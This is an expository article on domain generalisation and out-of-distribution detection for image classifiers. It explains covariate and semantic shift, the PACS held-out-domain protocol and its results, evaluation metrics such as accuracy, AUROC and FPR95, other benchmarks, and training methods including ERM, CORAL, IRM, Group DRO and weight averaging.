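# Domain generalisation benchmarks and the detection of shifted inputs

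## Two tasks: classifying in a new style and flagging unfamiliar inputs

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a machine-learning model on data from several sources so that it also works on data from a source it was not trained on. The usual test case is image classification, in which a model learns from labelled pictures to assign each new picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Out-of-distribution detection is the related problem of recognising that an input differs from the training data, so that the system can withhold its answer. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie and should reject it instead of labelling it as a dish.

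Both problems arise because most training methods assume that future inputs will resemble past ones, and often they don't. The survey *Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Torralba and Efros in which a classifier that detected people reached 99.6% accuracy on new pictures from the collection it was trained on, but 11.8% on pictures from another collection. A designer can make the classifier accurate on more kinds of input, or add a detector, which scores each input and flags it when the score passes a threshold. The system then withholds the classifier's answer for the flagged input and passes the input to a person or a fallback. A deployed system usually needs both remedies, and someone has to decide which inputs get which. Research on the two has nevertheless mostly used separate benchmarks (fixed datasets with fixed scoring rules).

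### Domains and shifts

Write X for an input, Y for its label and 𝒴 for the label set, the list of classes that the classifier can output. A domain is a source or style of data with its own distribution. Formally, as Zhou and colleagues define it, a domain is a joint distribution P(X,Y), which gives the probability of each pairing of input and label. It splits into two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

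P(X) describes what the inputs look like and how often each kind occurs. P(Y|X) gives the probability of each label given the input. Photographs and pencil sketches are different domains because a typical sketch would be very improbable under the distribution of photographs. The training domains are called source domains, and the unseen test domain is called the target domain.

Under covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) and 𝒴 stay the same. For example, the pictures may look different while the definition of a horse stays the same. Under semantic shift, inputs belong to classes outside 𝒴. Definitions of semantic shift vary somewhat. Yang and colleagues describe it as a change in P(Y), the frequencies of the labels, which also changes P(X) because pictures of new classes look different. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*,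 define it as a change in P(Y|X) with P(X) roughly constant, but in their experiments they use the simpler test of whether the class was absent from training. This is the practical test, by which a shift is semantic if the correct label is missing from the classifier's list and covariate if it is there.

The assumption that P(Y|X) is stable can fail. Zhou and colleagues point out that it is safe when the input causes the label, but when the label causes the input, a change in P(X) can also change P(Y|X). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) assembled seven image collections for *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They found that in one, a set of artificially coloured handwritten digits, the domain affects how images map to labels. They judged that in the other six, the domain changes the images but probably gives a classifier no information about that mapping.

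The term "out-of-distribution" covers more than one kind of shift. For a classifier trained on photographs of horses, a sketch of a horse and a photograph of a bicycle are both out-of-distribution. The classifier could in principle label the sketch correctly, but it has no correct label for the bicycle.

### What each setup may see before the test

In ordinary supervised learning, the training and test data come from the same distribution. The standard procedure is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which picks the classifier f with the smallest average error on the n training examples:

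minimise (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ is a loss, a number that grows as the prediction for example i gets further from its label. With several source domains, ERM pools their data and ignores which domain each example came from. Training usually starts from a backbone, a network already trained on a large general collection of images.

In domain adaptation, the target distribution may differ from the source, but the learner trains on some target data, typically unlabelled, along with labelled source data, as *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) sets out. For example, a classifier that will face sketches gets unlabelled sketches during training. These provide information about the target's P(X), which an algorithm can use to bring its internal representation of sketches closer to that of photographs.

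In domain generalisation, the learner has labelled data from the source domains and no data from the target, labelled or unlabelled. Test-time training is an intermediate setting in which the model adjusts itself on a single test input or a small batch as the data arrive.

The restriction has a practical origin. According to Zhou and colleagues, Blanchard and colleagues introduced the problem in 2011 for a medical task, sorting the cells in patients' blood samples by type. A classifier built from past patients' data did not generalise to new patients, and collecting data from each new patient to retrain it was impractical. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that, without target data, the learner must assume that some statistical regularity holds across the source domains and will also hold in the target. For example, a classifier might learn from photographs, paintings and cartoons that horses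 have a certain outline, which a sketch preserves. It might instead rely on the texture of the coat, which a sketch leaves out, and nothing in the source data guarantees that the classifier will learn to use the outline.

### Four inputs

*Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) introduced PACS, a benchmark with seven classes (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person) and four domains (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches). Suppose a classifier for these seven classes, trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons, receives four new pictures.

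**A sketch of a horse** shows covariate shift alone, which is the case PACS was built to test. A classifier succeeds if it outputs "horse", because, as Li and colleagues put it, "a dog is a dog" however it is depicted. Standard detection benchmarks leave out such pictures, since they take familiar inputs from the training distribution and unfamiliar ones from classes outside the training labels. Yang and colleagues warn benchmark builders to keep the two sets of labels from overlapping. Full-spectrum benchmarks do include such pictures. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes these benchmarks as treating covariate-shifted inputs of known classes as in-distribution, so a detector succeeds if it accepts the sketch. Some researchers would instead count flagging the sketch as success, because accuracy tends to fall under covariate shift.

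**A photograph of a bicycle.** The style is familiar and only the class is new. PACS contains no such picture, because Li and colleagues assume the same label set in every domain. If one slipped in, the classifier would still name one of its seven classes. Its last layer produces seven numbers f₁ to f₇, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

The classifier's probabilities always add up to one across the seven classes, and it outputs the class with the largest. Probabilities close to one seventh each would suggest that something was wrong, but this information is lost when the classifier outputs only the top class. A method succeeds on a detection benchmark if it scores the bicycle as more unusual than the familiar photographs.

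A sketch of a bicycle has both a semantic shift (a new class) and a covariate shift (a new style). Yang and colleagues want a system to detect the semantic shift while staying robust to the covariate shift. PACS again has no such picture. A detection benchmark that included it would count a flag as success, but the flag would be weak evidence of a good detector, because a rule that reacted only to pencil lines on white paper would also flag the bicycle. That rule would flag the sketch of a horse too, so a test needs both sketches to distinguish a detector of new classes from a detector of new styles.

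Suppose a sketch is too crude for anyone to name, but the person who drew it meant a horse and the dataset records "horse". PACS would then count "horse" as right and everything else as wrong. If the drawing is equally compatible with all seven classes, P(Y|X) is one seventh for each, and the best possible classifier is right one time in seven on drawings like it, however it is trained. The sensible response is to decline, but PACS gives no credit for declining. Detection benchmarks don't reward flagging the sketch either. Its recorded label belongs to a known class, so a standard benchmark would leave it out and a full-spectrum one would penalise the detector for flagging it. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) lists missing evidence in the image among the causes of ordinary misclassification, which can happen with no shift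 at all. An input can therefore deserve a flag for reasons unrelated to its style or class.

### What the scores contain

PACS reports accuracy on the target domain, the share of the n test pictures for which the predicted label ŷ matches the true one:

accuracy = (1/n) · Σ 1[ŷ(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

The bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Every test picture enters the sum, so an abstention could only count as an error. The formula therefore gives accuracy at 100% coverage, where coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers rather than flags. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) instead computes coverage over in-distribution inputs only.

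Detection benchmarks use other quantities. Let s(x) be the detector's score, higher for more unusual inputs. AUROC is the chance that a random shifted input scores higher than a random familiar one:

AUROC = P( s(x_shifted) > s(x_familiar) )

AUROC is 50% for a detector that guesses and 100% for a perfect one, and it doesn't require choosing a threshold. FPR95 is the share of shifted inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. If the shifted inputs are 1,000 bicycle photographs and the detector accepts 200 of them at that threshold, FPR95 is 20%.

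Of a system's two outputs, accuracy uses only the predicted label ŷ, and both detection measures use only the score s. Accuracy on PACS therefore does not measure whether a system abstains when it should, and AUROC does not measure whether the classifier correctly labels the inputs that the detector accepts. Detection studies commonly report accuracy as well, but as a separate figure for familiar inputs, without showing whether the inputs the detector flagged were the ones the classifier got wrong.

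| | Domain generalisation benchmark, such as PACS | Standard detection benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A classifier, on labelled data from several source domains | A classifier on one labelled dataset, plus a detector |
| Test set | Known classes in an unseen domain | Familiar inputs mixed with inputs from unknown classes |
| Output for each input | One of the known labels | A score for how unusual the input is |
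| Measure | Accuracy over all test inputs | AUROC and FPR95, with accuracy on familiar inputs as a separate figure |
| Left unmeasured | Abstention, and behaviour on unknown classes | Whether flags fall on wrong answers, and accuracy on known classes in a new style |

*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can detect unknown classes almost perfectly and still classify shifted inputs less accurately than clean ones. The experiment applied an existing detection method called WOODS to handwritten digits, with pictures of clothing as the unknown classes and corrupted digits as the covariate shift. The detector reached an AUROC of 99.88% against the clothing, but the classifier trained along with it scored almost ten points lower on corrupted digits (88.10%) than on clean ones (97.88%).

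The benchmark can also penalise a detector for usefully flagging a familiar input. Suppose the seven-class classifier labels an ordinary photograph of a dog "horse". Flagging the photograph as suspicious would stop a wrong answer, but it lowers the detector's score because the photograph is labelled "in-distribution". *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) criticises this, as do Jaeger and colleagues, who point out that the usual protocol sorts inputs by an outlier label "irrespective of the classifier's correctness", although the stated purpose of most papers in the field is to detect classifier failures.

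Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not separate a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) simulated such a detector by using the true in-or-out labels, across 27 shifted datasets and two network architectures. Wrong answers still got through, because the detector does not flag familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong. When inputs belonged to unknown classes, every flag removed a wrong answer, because none of the available labels could have been right. For other kinds of shift, the classifier had labelled a considerable share of the flagged inputs correctly.

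Predicting errors is thus a different task from detecting unfamiliar inputs. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) already treated the two separately, though it used the same simple score for both, the largest softmax probability. Li, Sha and colleagues report that the two tasks were still usually evaluated separately ten years later.

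The division between the two tasks also appears in document classification. RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, such as letters and invoices, all from lawsuits against tobacco companies. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) test classifiers trained on it with two further collections, one of documents in the same categories from other sources and one of documents that fit no category. They also corrected the many wrong labels in the training data and retrained nine models. All nine became more accurate on the known categories from new sources, by between 1.9 and 13.8 percentage points; ResNet-50 went from 62.1% to 75.5%. All nine also became more confident on the documents that fit no category, where confidence ought to be low, so they were no more likely to reject them. Confidence still separated the two new collections better than before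 in eight of the nine models, which Larson and Leach attribute to higher confidence on the known categories.

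## Running the held-out-style test on PACS

PACS contains 9,991 images in seven classes: 1,670 photographs, 2,048 art paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches. Li and colleagues assembled the set from four sources and kept only classes that the sources shared. Caltech256 supplied photographs, TU-Berlin supplied sketches, Sketchy supplied both, and Google Images supplied the paintings, the cartoons and more photographs.

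### Why photographs alone seemed too easy

Earlier benchmarks contained only photographs. One of the most popular, VLCS, combines four research collections (PASCAL VOC 2007, LabelMe, Caltech101 and SUN09) and treats each as a domain. It has five classes: bird, car, chair, dog and person. Its domains differ because the people who built the collections chose and framed their pictures differently.

Li and colleagues objected to such benchmarks on practical grounds. Photographs are abundant, so a developer who needs a classifier for a new kind of photograph can usually collect some. For a particular style of drawing, enough examples may not exist. They also thought pretrained networks had already closed much of the gap between photo collections. On VLCS, AlexNet (an image classifier from 2012) reached 72.0% after ordinary training on the pooled source domains, while the best of the earlier purpose-built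 methods reached 68.6%. The comparison slightly favours AlexNet because all its layers could be adjusted, while the earlier methods worked on fixed features.

To check that PACS was harder, Li and colleagues measured the distance between domains in two ways. They first ran the images through a pretrained network, averaged the resulting features within each domain, and turned each average into a probability distribution with softmax. They then compared source and target domains:

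shift = (1/(m·n)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ · KL(Sᵢ ‖ Tⱼ)

Sᵢ is the distribution for source domain i, Tⱼ is the distribution for target domain j, and n and m are the numbers of source and target domains. The weight λᵢ accounts for domains of unequal size. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. Boulton and Hall (2019) give the averages as 0.85 for PACS and 0.07 for VLCS in *Artistic Domain Generalisation Methods are Limited by their Deep Representations*.

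Li and colleagues' other measurement used accuracy. For each domain, they trained one classifier on that domain and another on the remaining three, then tested both on that domain. The second classifier's accuracy was lower by an average of 20.2 percentage points on PACS and 10.0 on VLCS. They treated within-domain accuracy as a ceiling, which would give a generalisation method about twice as much room to improve on PACS as on VLCS.

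However, accuracy can be low even when the drop is small. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports that ordinary pooled training of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, averages 84.1% on PACS but only 74.5% on VLCS. Many of the errors on VLCS probably have little to do with the change of domain, since a classifier trained on the same collection it was tested on would make them too.

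### The procedure

The standard test on PACS holds out one domain at a time. With sketches as the first target, it runs as follows.

1. Put all 3,929 sketches aside.
2. Pool the other 6,062 pictures and split them 9:1, which gives about 5,456 training images and 606 validation images.
3. Take a backbone pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Replace its last layer with one that has seven outputs, and train the network on the training images.
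4. Measure accuracy on the validation images during training, and keep the version of the network that does best.
5. Run that version on every sketch and record the accuracy.
6. Go back to the pretrained backbone and repeat with paintings, cartoons and photographs as the target. Average the four accuracies.

The validation images in step 4 all come from source domains, so the step favours networks that are good at photographs, paintings and cartoons. Using the sketches to choose the version would give a better score, but a developer without sketches could not expect to get it. In *Frustratingly Simple Domain Generalization via Image Stylization*, Somavarapu, Ma and Kira (2020) reported results for both ways of choosing. With ResNet-18, their method scored 79.9% on sketches when they chose by validation accuracy and 81.5% when they took the best target accuracy seen during training.

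Repeated runs also matter, because the sketch result is often the least stable of the four and a single run could easily reverse the order of two methods. In a comparison in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), the method SAGM scores 81.0% on sketches with a spread of 3.2 points either way, compared with 0.6 points on photographs.

The final figure is the average accuracy of four different classifiers, not the accuracy of any one of them. It also weights the domains equally, although PACS has more than twice as many sketches as photographs.

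### Results by domain

The 2017 results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how to read a PACS table. All four methods below began with networks of AlexNet's generation. Pooled training is ERM on the three source domains together. uDICA projects fixed features into a space where the source domains look alike. DSN, which Li and colleagues borrowed from domain adaptation, is a network with some parts shared across domains and others specific to each domain. Their own method gives each layer a shared set of weights plus an adjustment for each source domain, and uses only the shared weights at test time.

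| Target domain | Pooled training | uDICA | DSN | Li and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 87.7% | 91.8% | 83.3% | 89.5% |
| Art painting | 63.3% | 64.6% | 61.1% | 62.9% |
| Cartoon | 63.1% | 64.5% | 66.5% | 67.0% |
| Sketch | 54.1% | 51.1% | 58.6% | 57.5% |
| Average | 67.1% | 68.0% | 67.4% | 69.2% |

Pooled training has an average accuracy of 67.1% across domains, but its accuracy was almost 90% on photographs and little more than 50% on sketches. If every picture counted equally, the average would fall to 63.7%, because sketches are the largest domain.

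The average can also rank methods in an unhelpful order. uDICA's average is slightly higher than DSN's, but it scores 7.5 points lower on sketches. Li and colleagues attributed uDICA's average mostly to its result on photographs, and they considered generalising to photographs the least useful case because photographs are plentiful.

The same thing happens in recent tables. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* reports an average of 87.3% for GMoE, a network that routes each input through a few of its many sub-networks, and 83.8% for ERM. GMoE scores 98.9% on photographs but 76.7% on sketches, slightly below ERM's 77.1%, so its whole 3.5-point advantage comes from the other three domains. SAGM has a lower average, 86.4%, but scores about four points higher than GMoE on sketches. A developer who expects sketches should probably prefer SAGM,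 although the large spread already mentioned applies here too.

Ordinary pooled training now gives much better results. With ResNet-50, the new run in *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* gives 94.7% on photographs, 82.6% on cartoons, 81.8% on paintings and 77.4% on sketches. The gap between photographs and sketches is 17 points, down from 34 with AlexNet. Training settings have also changed since 2017, but the change of backbone probably explains most of the improvement, since the method is the same.

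Two honest measurements of the same method can differ by a few percentage points. The same table lists earlier published figures for ERM with ResNet-50, which average 85.5%, compared with 84.1% in the new run. For CORAL, a method that aligns the feature statistics of the source domains, the published average is 86.2% and the new one is 82.9%. CORAL therefore ranks above ERM in the published figures but below it in the new run. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz set out to address this problem by running many methods under the same conditions.

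### Texture and outline

A sketch keeps an animal's outline but drops its texture, so a network that relies mainly on texture should do well on photographs and badly on sketches. The results in PACS tables roughly follow this pattern.

There is good evidence that networks can work this way. Somavarapu and colleagues cite a finding by Gatys and colleagues about VGG19, a standard image classifier. A simple linear classifier given only a summary of the textures in VGG19's features was almost as accurate as the full network, so texture is nearly enough to classify ordinary photographs. Somavarapu and colleagues also cite Geirhos and colleagues, who found that common convolutional networks (the family that includes AlexNet and ResNet) relied far more on texture than people did, who relied mostly on shape.

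Somavarapu and colleagues then tested whether weakening the reliance on texture would raise accuracy on PACS. During training, each image had a 10% chance of being replaced by a restyled copy. A style-transfer network kept the image's content but gave it the colours and surface patterns of another image. The label stayed the same, so colours and surface patterns became less reliable clues to the class. One version took the styles from a separate collection of paintings. Another took them only from the other source domains, so when sketches were held out, a photograph could take on the look of a cartoon but not of a sketch.

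The version that used only source domains scored 79.9% on sketches with ResNet-18. Of the five earlier methods tested under the same procedure, four scored between 70.3% and 73.0% and one scored 77.8%. On photographs it scored 96.3%, barely above the 96.1% of the best earlier method. With AlexNet it scored 71.2% on sketches, about 4.5 points above the best earlier result. These results fit the texture explanation, which predicts a gain concentrated on sketches.

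The evidence is inconclusive because restyling changes colour and line as well as texture, and because the comparison is with other published methods rather than the same network trained without restyling. Somavarapu and colleagues partly addressed this with a more direct test, using pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. Networks trained with restyled images became better at naming the shape, while their ability to name the texture hardly changed. They seem to have learned to use shape while still using texture.

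Boulton and Hall reached a similar view with a more unusual method. They set the weights of AlexNet's last layer to random values, froze them, and trained only the layers below. Accuracy on sketches rose from 56.0% to 63.0%, better than any of the more elaborate methods they compared, while accuracy on photographs stayed at about 88% and accuracy on paintings fell by a point. They argue that a trainable last layer can learn a separate grouping for each source domain, whereas a frozen one forces the lower layers to align all depictions of a horse with one fixed direction.

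They concluded from this and earlier literature that texture is insufficient for recognition across styles and that networks need to represent shape and structure. The experiment supports this only indirectly, since it did not manipulate texture. The frozen network also had extra training, because it started from the finished baseline's weights. Their best supporting example is a separate recogniser by Wu and colleagues, which represents each class as a weighted graph and was the only one they knew of whose accuracy did not fall across depictions.

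Texture, too, is probably only part of the problem. In *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, Cheng and Li (2026) trained classifiers on four versions of handwritten digits (clean, noisy, blurred and low-contrast) and tested them on other versions. ERM scored 92.8% on digits rotated by 20 degrees, but 9.8% on digits with black and white swapped, which is about what guessing would give with ten classes. The swap leaves every outline in place. The swapped digits also still contained usable information, since Cheng and Li's own method, which keeps only the parts of the representation that affect predictions consistently across source domains, scored 85.4% on them. So a network can fail on a new style that preserves shape because it has learned the shape in only one form.

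### The direction of transfer

Photographs are the easiest target in every PACS table above, and the backbone is a large part of the reason. Before the test begins, it has already learned from more than a million labelled photographs. Holding out the 1,670 photographs in PACS keeps those particular pictures from the network, but photography as a style is already familiar to it. Sketches are a more genuine test for a backbone pretrained on ImageNet. (Backbones pretrained on images from the web have seen sketches too, and their scores on PACS are now close to the ceiling.)

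The standard test can't cleanly isolate the effect of transfer direction, because each target comes with a different set of three source domains. Training on two domains and testing on the other two solves this, since the two pairs can be swapped. In Cheng and Li's experiments, ERM averaged 72.3% when trained on the detailed styles (paintings and photographs) and tested on the sparse ones (cartoons and sketches), 12.5 points lower than the 84.8% it averaged in the opposite direction.

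The 84.8% accuracy is an average over photographs and paintings, for a classifier trained on cartoons as well as sketches. It does not give the accuracy on photographs after training on sketches alone, so it is not enough to conclude that transfer from sketches to photographs is solved.

The advantage can disappear when pretraining supplies less. *Disentangling Content from Style to Overcome Shortcut Learning* (2025) reports an experiment on DomainNet, a much larger collection of styles, with networks that learn by filling in hidden patches of an image. Networks trained on clip art, infographics and quick line drawings did not generalise well to photographs, paintings and sketches, and swapping the training and test styles gave markedly different results. The paper attributes this to the quick drawings, which contain so little texture that the network can learn almost no low-level features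 from them.

#### Training on a single domain

Single-source protocols are stricter. The classifier trains on one domain and is tested on the other three, so it can't compare styles to learn what varies and what stays the same. Some studies train only on photographs, which matches the usual situation of a developer who has many photographs but no images in other styles. Others train on each domain in turn and report the average over the three targets.

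In *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization*, Heidari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet, on PACS photographs alone. Their method creates five altered versions of the photographs, for example with shifted colours or distorted geometry, and learns to adjust the network's features to each version. It scored 70.5% on paintings, 69.5% on sketches and 55.9% on cartoons. MixUp, a common technique that blends pairs of training images, scored 52.8%, 23.2% and 17.0% respectively, while guessing would score about 14%.

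Cartoons were harder than sketches here for both MixUp and the new method, although photo-to-sketch is usually described as the hardest transfer. Both styles are hard for weaker methods. The strongest recent methods have improved much more on sketches than on cartoons, possibly because alterations such as inverting the image and reducing the number of tones produce something like a drawing. Cartoons also exaggerate proportions, which no photo filter can reproduce.

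Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *PAPT++*, trained on each domain in turn. Their method, also called PAPT++, uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce new pictures of each class that are hard for the current classifier to classify, and adds them to the training data. The table gives the average accuracy over the three unseen domains.

| Only source domain | ERM, ResNet-18 | PAPT++, ResNet-18 | ERM, ResNet-50 | PAPT++, ResNet-50 |
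|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 33.7% | 61.1% | 48.1% | 74.5% |
| Art painting | 65.4% | 70.0% | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| Cartoon | 64.2% | 80.5% | 79.9% | 82.1% |
| Sketch | 34.2% | 82.2% | 59.6% | 81.7% |

With ordinary training, photographs are the worst single source for both backbones. Sketches are hardly better with ResNet-18, at 34%, and another plain ResNet-18 run in the same paper gives only 27.5% from sketches. These figures are averages over photographs, paintings and cartoons, so accuracy on photographs alone may be higher. Even so, averages this low are hard to reconcile with the idea that a pretrained backbone makes sketches an easy starting point. ResNet-50 does considerably better from sketches than from photographs, as expected.

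Paintings and cartoons are much better sources. Both have colour and surface detail, like photographs, but they vary in ways that photographs don't, so a network trained on them is less likely to depend on one exact texture.

In the PAPT++ column, sketches go from one of the two worst sources to the best with ResNet-18. The likely explanation is the generator, whose prompts have the form "a photo of a [class]". A classifier with only sketches for source data therefore also receives synthetic pictures resembling its targets. The result no longer measures what a network can learn from sketches alone, though this may be a sensible way to build a classifier.

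### Other benchmarks

PACS varies only the style of depiction, and has few classes and a moderate number of pictures. Other benchmarks vary different things. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) lists the sizes of the first four benchmarks below.

| Benchmark | Size | What changes between domains |
|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 10,729 images, 5 classes | The research collection a photograph comes from |
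| Office-Home | 15,588 images, 65 classes | Style: art, clip art, product pictures, everyday photographs |
| Terra Incognita | 24,788 images, 10 classes | The location of a wildlife camera |
| DomainNet | 586,575 images, 345 classes | Style: clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs, sketches |
| Rotated MNIST | 70,000 images, 10 classes | The angle of a handwritten digit |
| Colored MNIST | 70,000 images, 2 classes | How the colour of a digit relates to its label |
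| ImageNet-Sketch | About 50,000 test images, 1,000 classes | Photographs in training, sketches in testing |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 test images, 200 classes | Photographs in training; paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions in testing |
| NICO++ | Over 200,000 images, 80 classes | The surroundings of the object, such as grass, water or dim light |
| WILDS | 10 datasets | Depends on the dataset: hospital, camera, region, year and others |

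WILDS and Terra Incognita come closest to a real deployment. In WILDS, a classifier has to find tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data, or recognise land use in satellite images taken in later years than the training images. Terra Incognita reproduces what happens when a conservation project puts up a camera in a new place. In each case, somebody would actually train a classifier on the source domains and use it on the target, and the target differs from the sources in ways that arise naturally.

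The shifts in NICO++ and VLCS are less realistic. Objects do appear in new surroundings, and companies do apply classifiers to photographs from new suppliers, but the domain boundaries follow the benchmark builders' categories. Office-Home has one realistic pairing, between product pictures and everyday photographs, which a shopping application might well face.

The style benchmarks (PACS, DomainNet, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R) match a deployment only if people will submit drawings or paintings, as in sketch-based image search. They are mainly useful as severe tests of a network's reliance on surface appearance. DomainNet can be especially hard. In experiments by Heidari and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained on DomainNet's photographs using the best of ten methods scored 43.5% on clip art, 31.9% on sketches and 7.1% on quick drawings. With 345 classes, 7.1% is well above chance, but some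 of the quick drawings may be too crude for anyone to name.

Rotated MNIST and Colored MNIST help to diagnose a method because the experimenter knows exactly what changed between domains. However, success on them is weak evidence that a method will cope with a new camera or hospital. The shift in Colored MNIST is also not covariate shift, since P(Y|X) changes between its domains.

Results on Terra Incognita suggest that Li and colleagues' complaint applied to the photo benchmarks of their day more than to photographs in general. Xu and colleagues list an average of 46.1% for ERM with ResNet-50, far below what the same kind of training achieves on PACS sketches, even though Terra Incognita contains only photographs and the backbone was trained on plenty of them. PAPT++ raises the average to 55.2%, mainly by gaining almost 20 points at one of the four camera locations and about 15 at another.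 It gains about six points at the third and is four points worse than ERM at the fourth.

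## Choosing a training method without seeing the target domain

Researchers have proposed dozens of alternatives to ERM for domain generalisation. Each assumes something about how the target domain will relate to the source domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that these assumptions are untestable, and that ERM itself assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. A developer therefore has to choose a method and its settings mostly on evidence from other datasets.

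### The main families of method

Write Rᵢ(f) for the average loss of classifier f on the training examples from source domain i. ERM minimises a weighted sum:

Σᵢ πᵢ · Rᵢ(f)

Here πᵢ is domain i's share of the pooled data. When photographs are the target in PACS, sketches make up 47% of the pool and get the same share of the weight, unless the developer draws equal batches from each domain. ERM should work well if the target resembles the pool. However, the objective doesn't favour a cue that works in every source domain over one that only works on average.

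Feature-matching methods try to make the source domains look alike inside the network. They treat the classifier as two parts, a featuriser φ that turns a picture into a list of numbers and a last layer w that turns those numbers into a label. CORAL adds a penalty for differences in the features' statistics:

Σᵢ Rᵢ(w∘φ) + λ · Σᵢ<ⱼ ( ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖² + ‖Cᵢ − Cⱼ‖² )

μᵢ is the mean of the features in domain i, Cᵢ is their covariance, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. DANN (domain-adversarial neural network) uses a second network D, which tries to guess from the features which domain a picture came from. The featuriser learns to make D fail:

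min over φ and w, max over D: Σᵢ Rᵢ(w∘φ) − λ · (D's loss at naming the domain)

Both methods assume that features which look the same across the source domains will also look the same in the target, and will still separate the classes. This can fail when the domains contain different proportions of each class. If one domain contains mostly people and another mostly houses, their feature distributions can only match if some houses have the same features as people. C-DANN, a variant, avoids this by matching the domains within each class.

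Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) allows the features to differ between domains but requires their relation to the label to stay the same:

minimise Σᵢ Rᵢ(w∘φ), where for every domain i no other last layer w′ gives a lower Rᵢ(w′∘φ)

If cows stand on grass in 95% of the pictures in one source domain and 70% in another, the best weight to put on grass differs between the two, so a single last layer can't be optimal in both while the features include the background. IRM should therefore drop the background and keep the shape of the animal. Implementations replace the strict condition with a penalty, again multiplied by a strength λ. VREx, a simpler related method, penalises the variance of the losses Rᵢ across domains. These methods need source domains that differ enough to expose the unreliable cues. If cows stood on grass equally often in every source domain, IRM would not discourage the use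 of grass as a cue.

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the loss on the worst source domain:

min over f, max over i: Rᵢ(f)

The algorithm shifts weight towards the domains with the highest loss gradually. Each domain has a weight qᵢ, and at every step the algorithm multiplies qᵢ by exp(η · lossᵢ), rescales the weights to add up to one, and takes a training step on the weighted loss. With three equal weights, losses of 0.2, 0.2 and 1.2, and η = 1, the third domain's weight rises from 33% to 58% in one step. Reducing the worst domain's loss protects against any target that is a mixture of the source domains, because the loss on a mixture can't exceed the loss on its worst part. Sketches are not a mixture of photographs, paintings and cartoons, so this guarantee does not cover the PACS test. The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) develops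 a compromise called EQRM, which minimises a high quantile of the losses across domains instead of the maximum. EQRM requires treating domains as random draws from one population, and three source domains give little information about a quantile.

Augmentation keeps the ERM objective but changes the pictures. The loss for each example becomes ℓ(f(T(x)), y), where T is a random transformation such as a crop or a change of colour. Inter-domain Mixup blends two pictures from different domains, pixel by pixel, and blends their labels in the same proportion. MixStyle works on the network's internal features z instead:

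z_mixed = σ_mix · (z − μ(z)) / σ(z) + μ_mix

μ(z) and σ(z) are the mean and standard deviation of each feature channel, which carry much of a picture's style. μ_mix and σ_mix blend those values with the values from another picture, so the content of one picture takes on part of the style of the other. The restyling experiments on PACS described above belong to the same family. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz think of augmentation as "feature removal", because a classifier trained on randomly recoloured pictures can't rely on colour. It helps if the transformations resemble the real difference between source and target, and if they leave the correct label unchanged.

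Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, turn this idea into a constraint. They first train a generative model G on the source domains to convert images from one domain's appearance to another's. They then train a classifier f to minimise the ordinary loss subject to f(x) = f(G(x, e)) for every domain e, so that the prediction can't change with the domain. They prove that, among classifiers that meet the constraint, this is equivalent to minimising the loss on the worst of all possible domains. The proof assumes that the domains differ only by covariate shift and that G captures this shift completely. Nobody can check these assumptions for an unseen style, and a G learned from photographs, paintings and cartoons may never produce anything like a sketch. Robey and colleagues report gains of up to 30 points over earlier methods on a group of benchmarks that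 includes PACS. Gains that large can't be on the PACS average, because ERM already exceeds 80% there.

Weight averaging leaves the objective alone and combines several versions of the network from a single training run. With θₜ for the weights after t steps, *SelfReg* (2021) gives the basic formula as:

θ_avg = (1/(k+1)) · Σᵢ θ_(m+ic), for i = 0 to k

The average of the model's weights starts at step m and includes every c-th version after that. *SWAD* (2021) instead averages the weights from every step between a start and an end chosen using validation loss, to leave out versions that have begun to overfit. The argument for averaging is that averaged weights tend to lie in flat minima, regions where the loss hardly changes when the weights move a little. If a new domain shifts the loss surface slightly, weights in a flat minimum should still have a low loss, whereas weights in a narrow minimum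 may end up with a much higher one. It is less clear why this should hold for a large shift.

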